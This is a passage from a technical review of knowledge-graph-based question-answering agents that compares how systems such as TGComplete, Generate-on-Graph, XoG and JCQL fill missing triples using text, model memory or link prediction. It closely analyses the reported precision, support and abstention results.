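Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, built a benchmark called BRINK to address both memorization and unanswerable questions. They used software to find rules that usually hold in a graph, such as that a child of someone's parent is that person's sibling. They then deleted triples that the rules could recover, kept the triples that the rules needed, and had GPT-4 write a question about each deleted triple. Finally, they replaced entity names with random numbers, so a question might be "Who is 139's brother?", which no model can answer from memory.

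Many of these questions have several correct answers. The team calls the one whose triple they deleted the hard answer, and reports how often a system's successes include it:

Hard Hits Rate = (share of questions where the system gives the hard answer) / (share where it gives any correct answer)

The results for Generate-on-Graph show how much an ordinary score can hide. The last column multiplies the two published figures.

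| Graph | Any correct answer | Hard Hits Rate | Hard answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, complete | 60% | 96% | 58% |
| Family, incomplete | 58% | 28% | 16% |
| FB15k-237 (from Freebase), complete | 46% | 57% | 26% |
| FB15k-237, incomplete | 20% | 23% | 5% |

On the Family graph, a set of artificial family trees, deleting triples lowered the ordinary score by only two points. The agent looked robust because it could still retrieve other correct answers, such as another of person 139's four brothers. It far less often named the brother whose triple was missing, even though the remaining triples implied the relationship. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Generate-on-Graph tends to fill gaps from the model's memory rather than by reasoning over other paths in the graph.

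This is good evidence about reasoning from the graph, but it isn't a fair estimate of how the agent performs in normal use. The agent's prompts and entity linking rely on real names, and the team had to adapt it to run on numbers. The mined rules are also only tendencies. The minimum confidence was 0.3, so a rule could qualify even if the graph confirmed fewer than a third of its predictions. A careful agent might reasonably decline to infer a film's budget currency from the country it was made in. To check that the questions were answerable, the team gave GPT-4o both the relevant path and the rule, and it got 90% to 94% of them right. An agent has to find the path itself and receives no rule.

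Zhou and colleagues also found that some systems' official code counts an answer as correct if the accepted name appears anywhere in the output. That code would accept "not Barack Obama" when the correct answer is Barack Obama. This problem is separate from whether the score shows where an answer came from.

### What a score would need to separate

A more useful report of an agent's performance would distinguish at least four outcomes. The table gives an example of each from the published runs, and hypothetical results for two agents on 100 questions.

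| Outcome | Example | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded and right | Belmont University, from Brad Paisley's stored education records | 55 | 20 |
| Ungrounded and right | Quebec, from a generated triple | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong | Orangemen | 10 | 40 |
| Abstained | Think-on-Graph's request for more information about the Appalachians | 30 | 0 |

Both agents have a Hits@1 of 60%, but when agent A gives an answer, it is right 86% of the time (60 out of 70), while agent B is right 60% of the time. A reader could trace 55 of agent A's answers to an outside source but only 20 of agent B's, which would matter to someone who has to audit the answers.

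It would also help to split the wrong answers by source. "Bright House Field" came from an outdated stored triple, so the remedy is to correct the graph, while the remedy for "Orangemen" is to check what the model writes. An abstention is correct if the question is unanswerable, but a missed opportunity if the graph can answer it.

El Khatib and Difallah report how often a chain from the graph supports an answer, including chains with predicted triples, but they report that rate separately from accuracy. Two overall rates can't fill in the first two rows of the table, for the same reason that GPT-4's two scores couldn't show which answers came from the graph and which came from memory. Filling them in requires knowing, for each answer, whether it was right and whether any step it needed came only from the model.

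## Checking generated triples against text

If a language model writes a missing triple from memory, the natural safeguard is to look for a passage that states it, and to leave the gap open if there isn't one. Kang and colleagues built TGComplete, which works this way, and compared it with Generate-on-Graph, in which the model writes the triple itself. They also tested the safeguard's assumption that a triple with a supporting passage is more likely to be correct than one without. They could test this because they used Xu and colleagues' deletion test, in which the experimenters know exactly which triples are missing.

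### How TGComplete fills a gap

TGComplete searches the graph much as Think-on-Graph does until it needs a triple (h, r, ?) whose tail is missing from the graph. It then follows five steps.

1. It searches a collection of Wikipedia articles using the head and the relation, and keeps the five best passages. The search combines BM25 with a neural method that looks for similar meaning. If the collection doesn't cover the entity, TGComplete looks it up on live Wikipedia.
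2. The language model reads the passages and extracts possible tails. TGComplete takes the tail with the most articles behind it and records the passages it came from.
3. It rejects the candidate if the relation can have only one value and the agent has already collected a different one. The check covers a hand-written list of 15 relations, such as date of birth and capital, plus ten keywords. It can catch a second birthplace for one person but not a wrong filming location for a show.
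4. It scores the candidate and admits it if the score is at least 0.5.
5. If the candidate fails, TGComplete tries again with a more specific search, at most twice, and never lowers the threshold. After the last failure it abstains: it leaves the gap open and doesn't let the model fill it from memory.

The score has two parts:

agreement = min(1, n / n₀)

score = 0.35 × agreement + 0.65 × entailment

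Here n is the number of different articles with a passage that mentions both the head and the tail, and n₀ is the value of n at which agreement reaches its maximum. The language model labels whether the passages support the triple, and entailment is 1 for "entailed", 0.6 for "uncertain" and 0 for "not entailed".

Kang and colleagues don't give a value for n₀. If it is 3, for example, and two articles mention both Cupertino and Pacific Standard Time, then the candidate (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time) has an agreement of 2/3, and the result depends on the model's verdict.

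| Verdict | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 0.35 × 2/3 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.88 | Admit |
| Uncertain | 0.35 × 2/3 + 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.62 | Admit |
| Not entailed | 0.35 × 2/3 + 0.65 × 0 = 0.23 | Reject |

The verdict largely determines whether a triple passes. An "entailed" triple scores at least 0.65 and always passes, while a "not entailed" one scores at most 0.35 and never does. Agreement matters only when the model is uncertain, and then it has to reach 0.11 / 0.35, or about 0.31. If n₀ is 3 or less, one article that mentions both the head and the tail is enough. An uncertain triple could therefore pass because one article mentions Cupertino and Pacific Standard Time, even if it doesn't connect them.

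The verdict also comes from the same model that runs the agent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt doesn't stop the model from using knowledge from its training, so an "entailed" verdict may sometimes reflect only that knowledge rather than the text.

### Correct triples that no passage supports

The main experiments used the small model Qwen2.5-7B on CWQ and WebQSP with either 20% or 40% of the crucial triples deleted, with 300 questions for each of the four combinations. The collection held 6,040 full Wikipedia articles, about 16 million words. Kang and colleagues chose articles on the questions' starting entities and on entities along their reasoning paths, so coverage should have been better than in a random collection of the same size.

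They first selected the correct filled triples, meaning those that matched either a deleted triple or one still in the graph. They then searched all 6,040 articles for passages that mentioned both the head and the tail, widening the window from 50 words to the whole article. They used a different model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether each matching passage entailed the triple. The table shows the share of correct triples that still had no support.

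| Question set | Generate-on-Graph | TGComplete |
|---|---|---|
| CWQ, 20% deleted | 89.8% | 75.9% |
| CWQ, 40% deleted | 96.4% | 86.1% |
| WebQSP, 20% deleted | 93.9% | 86.4% |
| WebQSP, 40% deleted | 94.4% | 92.4% |

Between 76% and 96% of the correct triples had no supporting passage. The wider search found support for only 4% to 14% of those that had lacked it at first, because most of the new matches were coincidences. For example, the only text that linked English to Cyprus was a mention of "James II of Cyprus", which isn't evidence that people there speak English.

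In these experiments, a system that rejected as false every triple for which it found no supporting passage would have discarded at least three-quarters of the correct triples.

### Why the search found so little

Kang and colleagues conclude that the head and tail of most Freebase facts aren't mentioned together in text. Some of these facts involve unnamed nodes or database identifiers, some are spread over several sentences or documents, and some concern obscure entities.

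Part of the result is inevitable because some nodes have no name, and no article will contain a code such as m.011zsc4_, the node for Larry Baer's leadership of the Giants. For structural relations of this kind, 94% to 100% of the triples had no support in the text. A better check would turn the node into a sentence, such as "Larry Baer has led the Giants since 2012", and look for that.

But the figure was also 88% to 92% for commonsense relations, to which this explanation doesn't apply. For these, the limits of the search probably matter more. The search needs both names in a single passage, so it can't combine an article that places Cupertino in California with another that puts California on Pacific time. It also leaves out infoboxes, tables and the rest of the web. Kang and colleagues list these limits and leave open whether a richer search would close the gap.

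Other work suggests that checking text would close much of the gap. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) matched facts in Wikidata to the subject's own Wikipedia page, counting infoboxes and tables as well as sentences, in 316 languages. It found a match for 67.9% of the facts, and human annotators judged about 92% of a sample of matches correct. The team also examined 300 facts without a match. The most common reason for the failure was paraphrase (45%), followed by infobox fields that the software couldn't interpret (28%) and missing links (18%), so a failed search often doesn't mean that the text lacks the fact. The 67.9% can't replace the figures in the table, because Wikidata as a whole differs from the gaps an agent meets while answering questions, but it is evidence against the idea that graph facts are mostly absent from text.

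*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a graph of 38.4 million triples built from the memory of GPT-5.1 alone. Human judges found direct support on the web for 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples, and an automated agent with web search found it for 92.8% of a sample of 1,000.

Several differences help explain the contrast. GPT-5.1 is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B, and the judges could search the whole web. GPT-5.1 could also choose which facts to state and phrase them in ordinary words, whereas a gap-filling agent needs one particular fact. The judges also saw a description of each triple's subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), which describes the same graph, reports that the share rated true fell to 80% when a judge saw only the triple. In an early version of the project, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via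 Extensive Materialization* (2024), the checker read five search snippets per triple and rated 31% of the triples as entailed and 61% as merely plausible. Measured support evidently depends a lot on the model, the wording of the facts and the search effort.

The 76% to 96% range is therefore best read as a result about one kind of check, which uses a single passage, from a few thousand articles, that names both the subject and object of a Freebase triple. An agent that has to work quickly could still realistically use this check, and the check's failures would be just as harmful.

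### Text that the model wrote

When designers lack text to check a triple against, they may be tempted to generate the text too. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (Cui, 2026) describes a system called GenVer that does this. A restricted search of Wikipedia had found no sentence for many Freebase triples, though Cui does not treat this as proof that none exists. GenVer has a model write a sentence for each triple, and a classifier then reads the triple and the sentence together.

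The classifier was right on 88.6% to 91.5% of its test triples, slightly more than the alternatives, so the generated sentences may be useful as an input. But they don't support the triples, and Cui states that they aren't independent evidence. For a triple recording MC Hammer's Grammy nomination, the model wrote that he won Album of the Year. For a false triple linking the film *The Grudge* to Buenos Aires, the model wrote a sentence about an unrelated song, and the classifier scored the triple 0.9998 out of 1. If a system stored such sentences next to its triples, a reader could easily mistake them for sources.

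### The comparison with Generate-on-Graph

Kang and colleagues tested both systems with the same model and questions. The table shows the results with 40% of the crucial triples deleted.

| | CWQ: Generate-on-Graph | CWQ: TGComplete | WebQSP: Generate-on-Graph | WebQSP: TGComplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |
| Triples admitted | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
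| Admitted triples that match a deleted one (precision) | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Deleted triples recovered (recall) | 8.8% | 6.5% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Rejected triples that were correct | None rejected | 24.4% | None rejected | 50.2% |

TGComplete admitted far fewer triples, and a larger share of them were right. No difference in answer accuracy was statistically significant on any of the four sets, but 300 questions per set are too few to establish that accuracy was equal. For CWQ, the data in the table are compatible with TGComplete being nearly six points worse or more than three points better. The pattern was similar on IKGWQ, the set built around real updates, where TGComplete answered 14.5% correctly, one point more than Generate-on-Graph.

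Precision is very low for both systems, but the figures understate how many of the generated triples were true. A triple counts as correct only if its head, relation and tail all match those of a deleted triple. The generated triple that places Montreal in Quebec would fail because Freebase has a different name for the relation. Strict matching probably lowers Generate-on-Graph's precision more, because its model makes up relation names, while TGComplete starts from a relation it is trying to complete.

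The published figures for precision and recall are also hard to reconcile. On CWQ, 2.6% of Generate-on-Graph's 507 triples matched, or about 13, compared with 15.2% of TGComplete's 158, or about 24. TGComplete seems to have recovered more of the deleted triples, yet its reported recall is lower. The two measures may use different matching rules, or some of the matches may be duplicates. Until the discrepancy is explained, the claim that TGComplete sacrifices recall for precision is less certain than it looks, though TGComplete clearly rejected many correct triples.

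### Applying the same check to generated triples

Unlike Generate-on-Graph, TGComplete takes its candidate triples from text and rejects some of them. To separate the effects of these two differences, Kang and colleagues ran Generate-on-Graph's candidates through TGComplete's check.

The check rejected 453 of 507 generated triples on CWQ (89%) and 285 of 370 on WebQSP (77%). Answer accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on CWQ and 2.0 points on WebQSP. The next table shows how well text supported the triples each system admitted. "Strictly supported" means the independent judge found that the source passages entailed the triple, and "no passage" means the search found no passage that could support it.

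| System | CWQ: strictly supported | CWQ: no passage | WebQSP: strictly supported | WebQSP: no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-on-Graph | 2.3% | 89.7% | 3.5% | 84.0% |
| Generate-on-Graph with the check | 11.1% | 83.3% | 3.5% | 88.2% |
| TGComplete | 16.8% | 34.8% | 11.7% | 46.7% |

The check rejected most of the generated triples, but more than four-fifths of those that passed had no passage supporting them. Only six of the 54 that passed on CWQ and three of the 85 on WebQSP were strictly supported. Kang and colleagues conclude that rejecting triples can't by itself create support, and that a system has to start from text to produce triples that text can support. This is convincing, because a triple taken from a passage at least has a source, while a model that writes the triple first may be looking for a passage that doesn't exist.

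TGComplete is supposed to abstain when support is absent, but the last row shows that over a third of the triples it admitted on CWQ had no passage under the common test, and only 26 of 155 were strictly supported. The agent's own check was evidently much less strict than the independent judge.

Models judge their own triples leniently. When DeepSeek-V3 ran TGComplete on CWQ and then judged the admitted triples itself, it rated 33.7% of them as strictly supported, while Qwen2.5-7B rated only 14.1% of the same triples that way. Qwen2.5-7B was the more lenient judge when the triples were its own, so general strictness probably doesn't explain the gap. Kang and colleagues therefore always used a different model as the judge for their published measurements. TGComplete itself lacks this protection because the agent's own model decides which triples to admit. Having a second model decide would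 be an easy improvement, although two models can share errors.

### Does support make a triple more likely to be correct?

Most correct triples lack support, yet a system that checks for support ended up with more correct ones. Kang and colleagues argue that this happened because support is a noisy but positive signal, so a supported triple is more likely to be correct.

In the paper's one direct comparison, textual support did not help distinguish correct triples from incorrect ones. Among Generate-on-Graph's triples on CWQ at 40% deletion, 4% of the correct ones had textual support, and so did 4% of the incorrect ones. A signal that is usually absent can still be reliable when present, but this result doesn't fit that pattern.

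By Bayes' rule, a filter that raises precision from 2.6% to 15.2% must pass correct triples L times as often as incorrect ones, where

L = (0.152 / 0.848) / (0.026 / 0.974) ≈ 6.7

The measured rates are both 4%, so their ratio, L, is about 1, and rounding can't explain the difference. Filtering by support as measured there would have left precision at about 2.6%.

On both question sets, the reported share of correct triples was higher among those that TGComplete rejected (24.4% and 50.2%) than among those it admitted (15.2% and 21.4%). Taken at face value, these figures mean that the check lowered precision, and that admitting every candidate on CWQ would have given a precision of about 21%. But the comparison may not be fair, because the paper seems to use "correct" in two ways. The precision figures count only matches with deleted triples, while the analysis of support also counts matches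 with triples still in the graph. If the figure for rejected triples uses the broader meaning, it will be higher for that reason.

The gain more likely came from TGComplete having better candidates. It extracted them from Wikipedia passages, while Generate-on-Graph relied on a small model's memory and made up its own relation names. The control experiment could have tested this, since it applied the check to a fixed set of generated triples. But Kang and colleagues report only answer accuracy and textual support for the 54 and 85 triples that passed, not how many matched a deleted triple. If precision among them was still near 2.6% on CWQ, the check added nothing, whereas precision near 15% would strongly support their explanation.

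Text can still help tell true triples from false ones. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) had models judge facts from existing graphs, first from memory and then with web pages. The pages excluded the graphs' own sources, such as Wikipedia, so that no fact was checked against the text it came from. On a set with ten common relations, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.89 for true facts and from 0.71 to 0.85 for false ones. On a sample of DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, with 1,092 different relations, web pages hardly helped any model spot false facts. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 for false facts rose only from 0.33 to 0.39. Text can therefore help a lot when the relation is familiar and the search returns many documents (about 155 per fact here). A gap-filling agent that reads five passages about an unusual Freebase relation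 has neither advantage.

Retrieved text can also mislead a model. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023), GPT-3 filled gaps in Wikidata, and accepting only its most confident answers brought precision above 90% for five relations. Adding retrieved text to the prompt worsened the results, because misleading passages made the model confident in wrong answers more often than good passages helped.

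### Whether the filled triples mattered

Rejecting most of the generated triples barely changed accuracy, so Kang and colleagues checked whether the answers depended on them. For each correct answer, they rebuilt the set of triples the agent had collected and examined how the answer could be reached.

| System and question set | Reachable through retrieved triples alone | Reachable only with an unsupported filled triple | Not reachable |
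|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-on-Graph, CWQ | 66.1% | 3.4% | 30.5% |
| Generate-on-Graph, WebQSP | 80.7% | 4.7% | 14.6% |
| TGComplete, CWQ | 66.1% | 4.3% | 29.6% |
| TGComplete, WebQSP | 79.5% | 8.8% | 11.7% |

By this measure, 95% to 97% of Generate-on-Graph's correct answers didn't depend on an unsupported triple. One exception relied on a generated link between Australia and constitutional monarchy, which happened to be true. Despite the check, TGComplete's correct answers on WebQSP relied on unsupported triples nearly twice as often as Generate-on-Graph's.

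The last column contains answers the model gave without using any path through the graph, stored or filled. They are correctly counted as independent of unsupported triples, but this isn't reassuring because they rely even more directly on the model's memory.

The first column probably overstates how many answers the graph supported. It counts an answer whenever retrieved triples formed a route to it, even if the model didn't use that route or the route didn't meet every condition in the question. In a case like the Guatemala question, stored triples might connect the department to the country while only a generated triple placed the country in Central America, and the answer would still count as reachable. The test also leaves many routes open because the deletions don't affect some questions at all. Generated triples may matter more where the graph has real gaps, and even a redundant one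 can mislead a reader or a later run.

Kang and colleagues also asked whether people could verify the final answers. Two annotators examined 120 cards without knowing which system had produced each one. They could verify 6.7% of TGComplete's answers and 5.0% of Generate-on-Graph's, a difference well within chance. TGComplete's triples were better supported, but this didn't make its answers detectably easier to verify. A source for one triple in a chain doesn't help much if the next triple has none, because verifying the answer requires checking every step.

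### Abstaining from a gap

The strongest case for TGComplete is the one Kang and colleagues make, that it is a policy for managing risk. An agent usually can't tell which unsupported triples are true. Admitting all of them fills the record with claims that nobody can check and gains few correct answers. Even if TGComplete had accepted every triple it rejected, the right answer would have become reachable for only 2.7% of its wrong answers on CWQ and 5.3% on WebQSP. TGComplete takes about 1.6 times as long per question as Generate-on-Graph. It is also a poor choice for someone who wants to complete the graph itself, because it discards so many correct triples.

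When an agent abstains on a triple, it must record the result as "could not verify", not "false". *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of when models decline to answer, makes the same distinction. It treats a model's denial that something exists as an unsupported claim if the model's only reason is that its sources don't mention it. Many correct triples lacked a passage, so an agent that recorded its rejections as false would create many errors. A later search, or a prediction from the graph's structure like those of El Khatib and Difallah, might still support an unverified triple.

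The program also has to enforce the rule, because models don't reliably abstain on their own. *KG-Guard* (2026) reports experiments in which a model answered questions from a retrieved part of a graph. When that part didn't contain the correct answer, the model abstained only 35% to 57% of the time, depending on the questions.

How strict the rule should be depends on the use. *Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system that abstains whenever a fact isn't stored, with no score or threshold. It almost never lets an unsupported answer through, but it can't fill any gaps. TGComplete's threshold of 0.5 is a compromise. Kang and colleagues set it by judgment, so it doesn't correspond to a particular error rate. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for answering questions from graphs that does use a chosen error rate. The user picks an acceptable risk, say 10%, and the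 method returns a set of answers meant to include a correct one at least 90% of the time. A similar method for single triples would be much more informative than "score above 0.5", but it would need examples that resemble the real gaps.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) argues that, at any threshold, a system's accuracy on the questions it answers means little without its coverage, the share of questions it answers. On CWQ, TGComplete admitted 155 candidate filled triples and rejected 261, so its coverage was about 37%.

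TGComplete keeps unsupported triples out of the record but can still give the user an unsupported answer. When it leaves a gap open, the agent continues, and if it runs out of useful searches, the model can answer from memory. Nearly 30% of its correct answers on CWQ came this way. To apply the same policy to answers, the agent would have to abstain in these cases, or at least state that the answer came from the model's memory. Abstaining would lower its accuracy score because the usual measures give no credit for it.

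## Filling gaps from the graph's own structure

When no passage supports a missing triple, the rest of the graph may still contain clues. Suppose a graph lacks Cupertino's time zone but stores Pacific Standard Time for Palo Alto, San Jose and a hundred other Californian towns. A program that has learned such patterns can propose the same time zone for Cupertino without reading any text. This is called link prediction. Saxena, Tripathi and Talukdar (2020) applied it to multi-hop questions over incomplete graphs, noting that the main alternative, searching related text, isn't always possible because such text may not be available.

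### Scoring a triple that the graph lacks

A link predictor gives any triple a score, φ(h, r, t). The design goal, as *New Frontiers of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* puts it, is that a true triple should score higher than a false one. ComplEx, a standard predictor from 2016, represents each entity and relation as a list of d complex numbers (an embedding) and calculates

φ(h, r, t) = Re(h₁r₁t̄₁ + … + h_d r_d t̄_d)

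where the bar flips the sign of a number's imaginary part and Re keeps the real part. Take d = 1 and some made-up values: 1 for Cupertino, i for the timezone relation, i for Pacific time and −i for Eastern time.

| Triple | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific) | Re(1 × i × −i) | 1 |
| (Cupertino, timezone, Eastern) | Re(1 × i × i) | −1 |
| (Pacific, timezone, Cupertino) | Re(i × i × 1) | −1 |

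An embedding model represents the graph's entities and relations as numbers, which it uses to score triples. Training adjusts the numbers until stored triples tend to outscore altered copies with the wrong head or tail. Towns with similar neighbours in the graph end up with similar numbers, so Cupertino gets a high score for Pacific time and a lower one for Eastern time, even though the graph has no time zone for it. The reversed triple, with Pacific time as the head and Cupertino as the tail, scores low, which is useful because most relations hold in only one direction.

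The predictor's score ranks candidates, but it isn't a probability. Some entity always ranks first, even when there is no true answer, such as when an agent asks for the spouse of someone who never married.

Predicting missing triples from the graph has an advantage over relying on a language model's memory, because researchers can hide some stored triples and count how often the predictor recovers them. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Knowledge Base Completion and Question Answering by Combining Large Language Models*, did this with 20,000 triples from a part of Wikidata, after deleting half of the edges in the training data. ComplEx ranked the true tail first for 12.7% of them and in the top ten for 27.7%. Their predictor, a small language model trained on the graph, ranked it first for 59.9%, so its top prediction was still wrong about two times in five.

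### How Explore-over-Graph chooses a missing link

El Khatib and Difallah's agent, Explore-over-Graph (XoG), uses ComplEx but has a language model choose among the predictions. Their example is a question about the spouse of the Prince of Wales. The language model splits it into two sub-questions, who holds the title and who that person's spouse is. If the graph lists no spouse for Prince William, the agent continues as follows:

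1. It collects candidate relations, both those stored for William and those common among entities of his type. For an entity of type t, the score of relation j is its share of all the relation entries for that type:

   ψ(j) = F[t, j] / Σₖ F[t, k]

F[t, j] is the number of times entities of type t have relation j. In the illustration, spouse scores 0.40 and parent 0.25. The language model reads the candidates (about 98 per question) in batches of 30 and keeps the relevant ones.
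2. ComplEx scores the graph's entities as possible tails of (Prince William, spouse, ?), and XoG takes the top K. If the list is long, a small text model first drops the names that fit the question poorly.
3. The language model picks an entity from the list, here Catherine, and the new link extends the path. The model then judges whether the path is enough to answer the question.

The relation and the entity both come from lists that the program compiled from the graph, so the language model can't make up a relation name or a person at this stage. Type statistics also remain reliable when triples are missing. On WebQSP, using the relations stored next to the starting entity, the model found the right relation for 80% of questions on the complete graph, but for only 35% when 40% of triples were deleted and 11% when 80% were deleted. With type statistics, it found the right relation for 77%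 to 78% of questions at every deletion level.

El Khatib and Difallah retrained ComplEx on each damaged graph so that deleted triples couldn't leak back in through the embeddings, but the language model could still supply them from memory. At 40% deletion, the correct entity ranked 15th on average in ComplEx's list, even when the experimenters gave it the correct relation. To choose that entity, the language model must pass over higher-ranked ones, with little to go on except the question and its own memory. Taking ComplEx's first choice instead of letting the language model choose lowered XoG's WebQSP score from 77.6% to 69.8%. The language model therefore probably relies partly on its memory to choose among the candidates the graph provides.

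### How much the predictions help

The next table compares Hits@1 at 40% deletion. Plan-on-Graph, a 2024 agent, plans and corrects its search much as XoG does but uses only stored triples.

| Agent | WebQSP, GPT-3.5 | CWQ, GPT-3.5 | WebQSP, GPT-4 | CWQ, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-on-Graph | 66.6 | 44.3 | 80.3 | 60.4 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 69.7 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 58.0 |
| XoG | 77.6 | 55.7 | 83.5 | 64.7 |

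With GPT-3.5, XoG beats Generate-on-Graph by about 11 points on both sets of questions. On CWQ, Plan-on-Graph beats Generate-on-Graph by 9.4 points without any link prediction. Better planning therefore probably explains much of XoG's lead there. Differences in scoring may too, since El Khatib and Difallah ran Plan-on-Graph themselves but not Generate-on-Graph. With GPT-4, XoG's lead over Generate-on-Graph shrinks to between three and four points.

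Switching link prediction off gives a cleaner test, and it shows that prediction clearly matters. Without it, XoG's score on WebQSP fell from 83.7% to 76.2% on the complete graph, from 77.6% to 62.0% with 40% of the crucial triples deleted, and from 72.3% to 67.0% with 80% deleted. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the agent without prediction did better with 80% of the triples missing than with 40%. El Khatib and Difallah suggest that the result depends on which triples are gone and which other routes remain. Alternatively, an agent with almost no graph may stop searching sooner and answer from memory, which would help here because GPT-3.5 scored 76.0% with no graph.

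XoG also did well on a Wikidata version of BRINK, the benchmark in which the remaining triples imply the missing one. Its F1 on the incomplete graph was 0.52, compared with 0.40 for the best competing method not specially trained for question answering. This version used real names, so the model's memory may have contributed to the scores.

Most of XoG's remaining errors come from failing to find the answer. At 40% deletion, the agent had not collected the correct answer in about 90% of its wrong answers on both question sets. In the other 10%, it had, but the language model picked something else. El Khatib and Difallah reasonably conclude that better link prediction would help most, but failures to find the answer already made up 84% of errors on WebQSP with the complete graph. As a share of all WebQSP questions, these failures rose from about 14% with the complete graph to 20% at 40% deletion,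 so most of them would have needed a better search as well as, or instead of, a better guess at missing facts.

### A small model that completes triples

JCQL, by Liu and colleagues, keeps Generate-on-Graph's loop and adds a fourth action, Complete[entity, relation], which calls their small model. The small model takes the head, the relation, a description of the head and some neighbouring triples as input and outputs possible tails. The program discards any that don't match an entity in the graph. The agent can still use Generate, and the large model selects which action to take.

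With GPT-4o-mini and 30% of the edges left, JCQL scored 73.0% on WebQSP and 50.2% on CWQ, compared with 68.4% and 47.6% for Generate-on-Graph. Across both datasets and two deletion levels, removing Complete lowered scores by 2.9 to 4.2 points, while removing Generate lowered them by 1.6 to 2.4. Complete, which uses the small model, was therefore more useful than Generate, although the differences are modest and the researchers deleted edges at random rather than along the gold path.

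They illustrate the benefit with a question about the Soviet Union's type of government. Without Complete, the agent wrote (soviet union, type of government, one-party socialist republic) and answered from it, although the graph contains neither the relation "type of government" nor the entity "one-party socialist republic". Without Generate, the agent asked the small model to complete (Soviet Union, instance of, ?), got "country" and "socialist state", and answered "socialist state".

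The second answer is better in one respect, because it has an identifier that lets the agent search it further. But "one-party socialist republic" is a fair description of the Soviet Union, even if a graph has no entry under that name. The example shows that restricting candidates prevents invented entries, but not that the restricted answer is truer or better supported.

JCQL returns stored, completed and generated triples in the same form, each under the heading "Observation". Liu and colleagues print one prompt with retrieved text in blue, generated text in red and completed text in green to help readers. The language model receives plain text, so only the action line above each observation indicates which kind it is.

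Training makes the origin of a completed triple harder to trace. For each training question, Liu and colleagues give the large model the correct answer and have it work out a path. They then fine-tune the small model on triples from these paths, including ones the large model wrote. Without this extra training, performance on test triples chosen from such paths was at least eight points lower. But the check against the correct answer covers the end of the path, not every triple on it. The small model could therefore learn a false triple from the large model's memory and later produce it as a completion that appears to have been learned from the graph.

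### A predicted triple is in no source either

Suppose the graph is missing Prince William's spouse triple, so XoG links him to Catherine. The agent has learned only that a model trained on other triples gave this link a high score. Nobody entered the link in the database, and the agent hasn't read a passage that states it. Under Romanchuk and Bondar's classification of tools, calculating the score is a computation, so Catherine's rank near the top of the candidates could count as an observation. Nobody has established that a high-ranking link is true, so the claim that she is William's spouse could not count as one.

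A reader can check the reasoning behind some predictions. If a program infers that two people are siblings because the graph stores the same parent for both, it can list the two stored triples and the rule. But an embedding score depends on thousands of triples, and no short list of them explains it.

El Khatib and Difallah print the finished path as Prince of Wales → holder → Prince William → spouse → Catherine. They describe no mark distinguishing predicted steps from stored ones, and they call an answer "graph-grounded" when such a path supports it. The term is more accurate here than it would be for a recalled triple, because the candidates depend on stored facts, but a reader who checked the database would find no entry for the last step. The program could detect this with a single lookup and label the step as predicted.

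*Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Abdallah, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes GLOW, a system that does label its predictions, at least for the language model. The predictions come from a graph neural network (GNN) trained to predict an entity's properties from its neighbours. When the question is whether the drug yohimbine is organic, for example, the prompt puts the network's answer under the instruction "Verify the following GNN Answer" and lists the stored triples separately. With Qwen3-8B, GLOW scored 83% on one-hop questions and 42% on two-hop ones, compared with 48% and 29% for Generate-on-Graph. The test suits GLOW because the questions are multiple choice and each type of question has its own trained network.

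Even a labelled prediction can mislead the model. On two-hop questions about the genre of creative works, GPT-4o-mini was right 72% of the time when the prompt contained only the stored triples. Adding the network's predictions lowered its accuracy to 44%, and the network's first choice was right only 22% of the time. The predictions helped on most other questions. The prompt therefore needs to include how often such candidates are right, as well as where they came from.

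Gao and Metaxas (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Edges*, address a different danger, that predicted links become permanent. Their agent links entities with similar embeddings, such as "butterflies" and "female butterflies", for only one search. They argue that storing this link as an equivalence could wrongly imply that butterflies in general lay eggs. Discarding the links after the search prevents the agent from later retrieving its guesses as facts. A link can still be wrong during the search, however. For example, linking "Springfield" to "Springfield Illinois" is right only if the source meant that Springfield. The language model prunes bad links using what it already knows, so this method also relies partly on the model's memory.

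### Keeping "unknown" apart from "false"

Kitzelmann's check is a way to handle predicted links without treating them as facts. When the question is which compounds treat a disease D without causing a side effect S, each condition has its own rule.

| Condition | Satisfied | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate treats D | The graph stores the triple | Never | The graph lacks the triple |
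| The candidate doesn't cause S | Never | The graph stores a triple saying that it does | The graph lacks such a triple |
| The candidate is a compound | Its recorded type is compound | Its recorded type is anything else | Never |

The first two rules follow the open-world assumption, but the rule for types has no "unknown" result, so a correct candidate with a missing or wrong type fails. Kitzelmann assumes that every stored triple is true and that every candidate is in the graph, but neither is guaranteed in real graphs.

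Each surviving candidate also gets a support score, which is the share of satisfiable conditions (here, the first and third) that the graph supports. A compound whose link to the disease is only predicted would score 1/2, because the graph records only its type. This score is more informative than an unmarked path. In the experiment, correct candidates averaged 1.00 before Kitzelmann removed 10% of the relevant edges and 0.95 afterward. The removal also lowered the share of correct answers among surviving candidates from 62% to 53%, because the check can reject a drug only if the graph stores its side effect.

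Predicted triples, like saved guesses, would defeat this check if they got into the graph. A predicted "causes" triple would do the most harm, because the check would reject a drug based on a guess.

### Generation as part of the query

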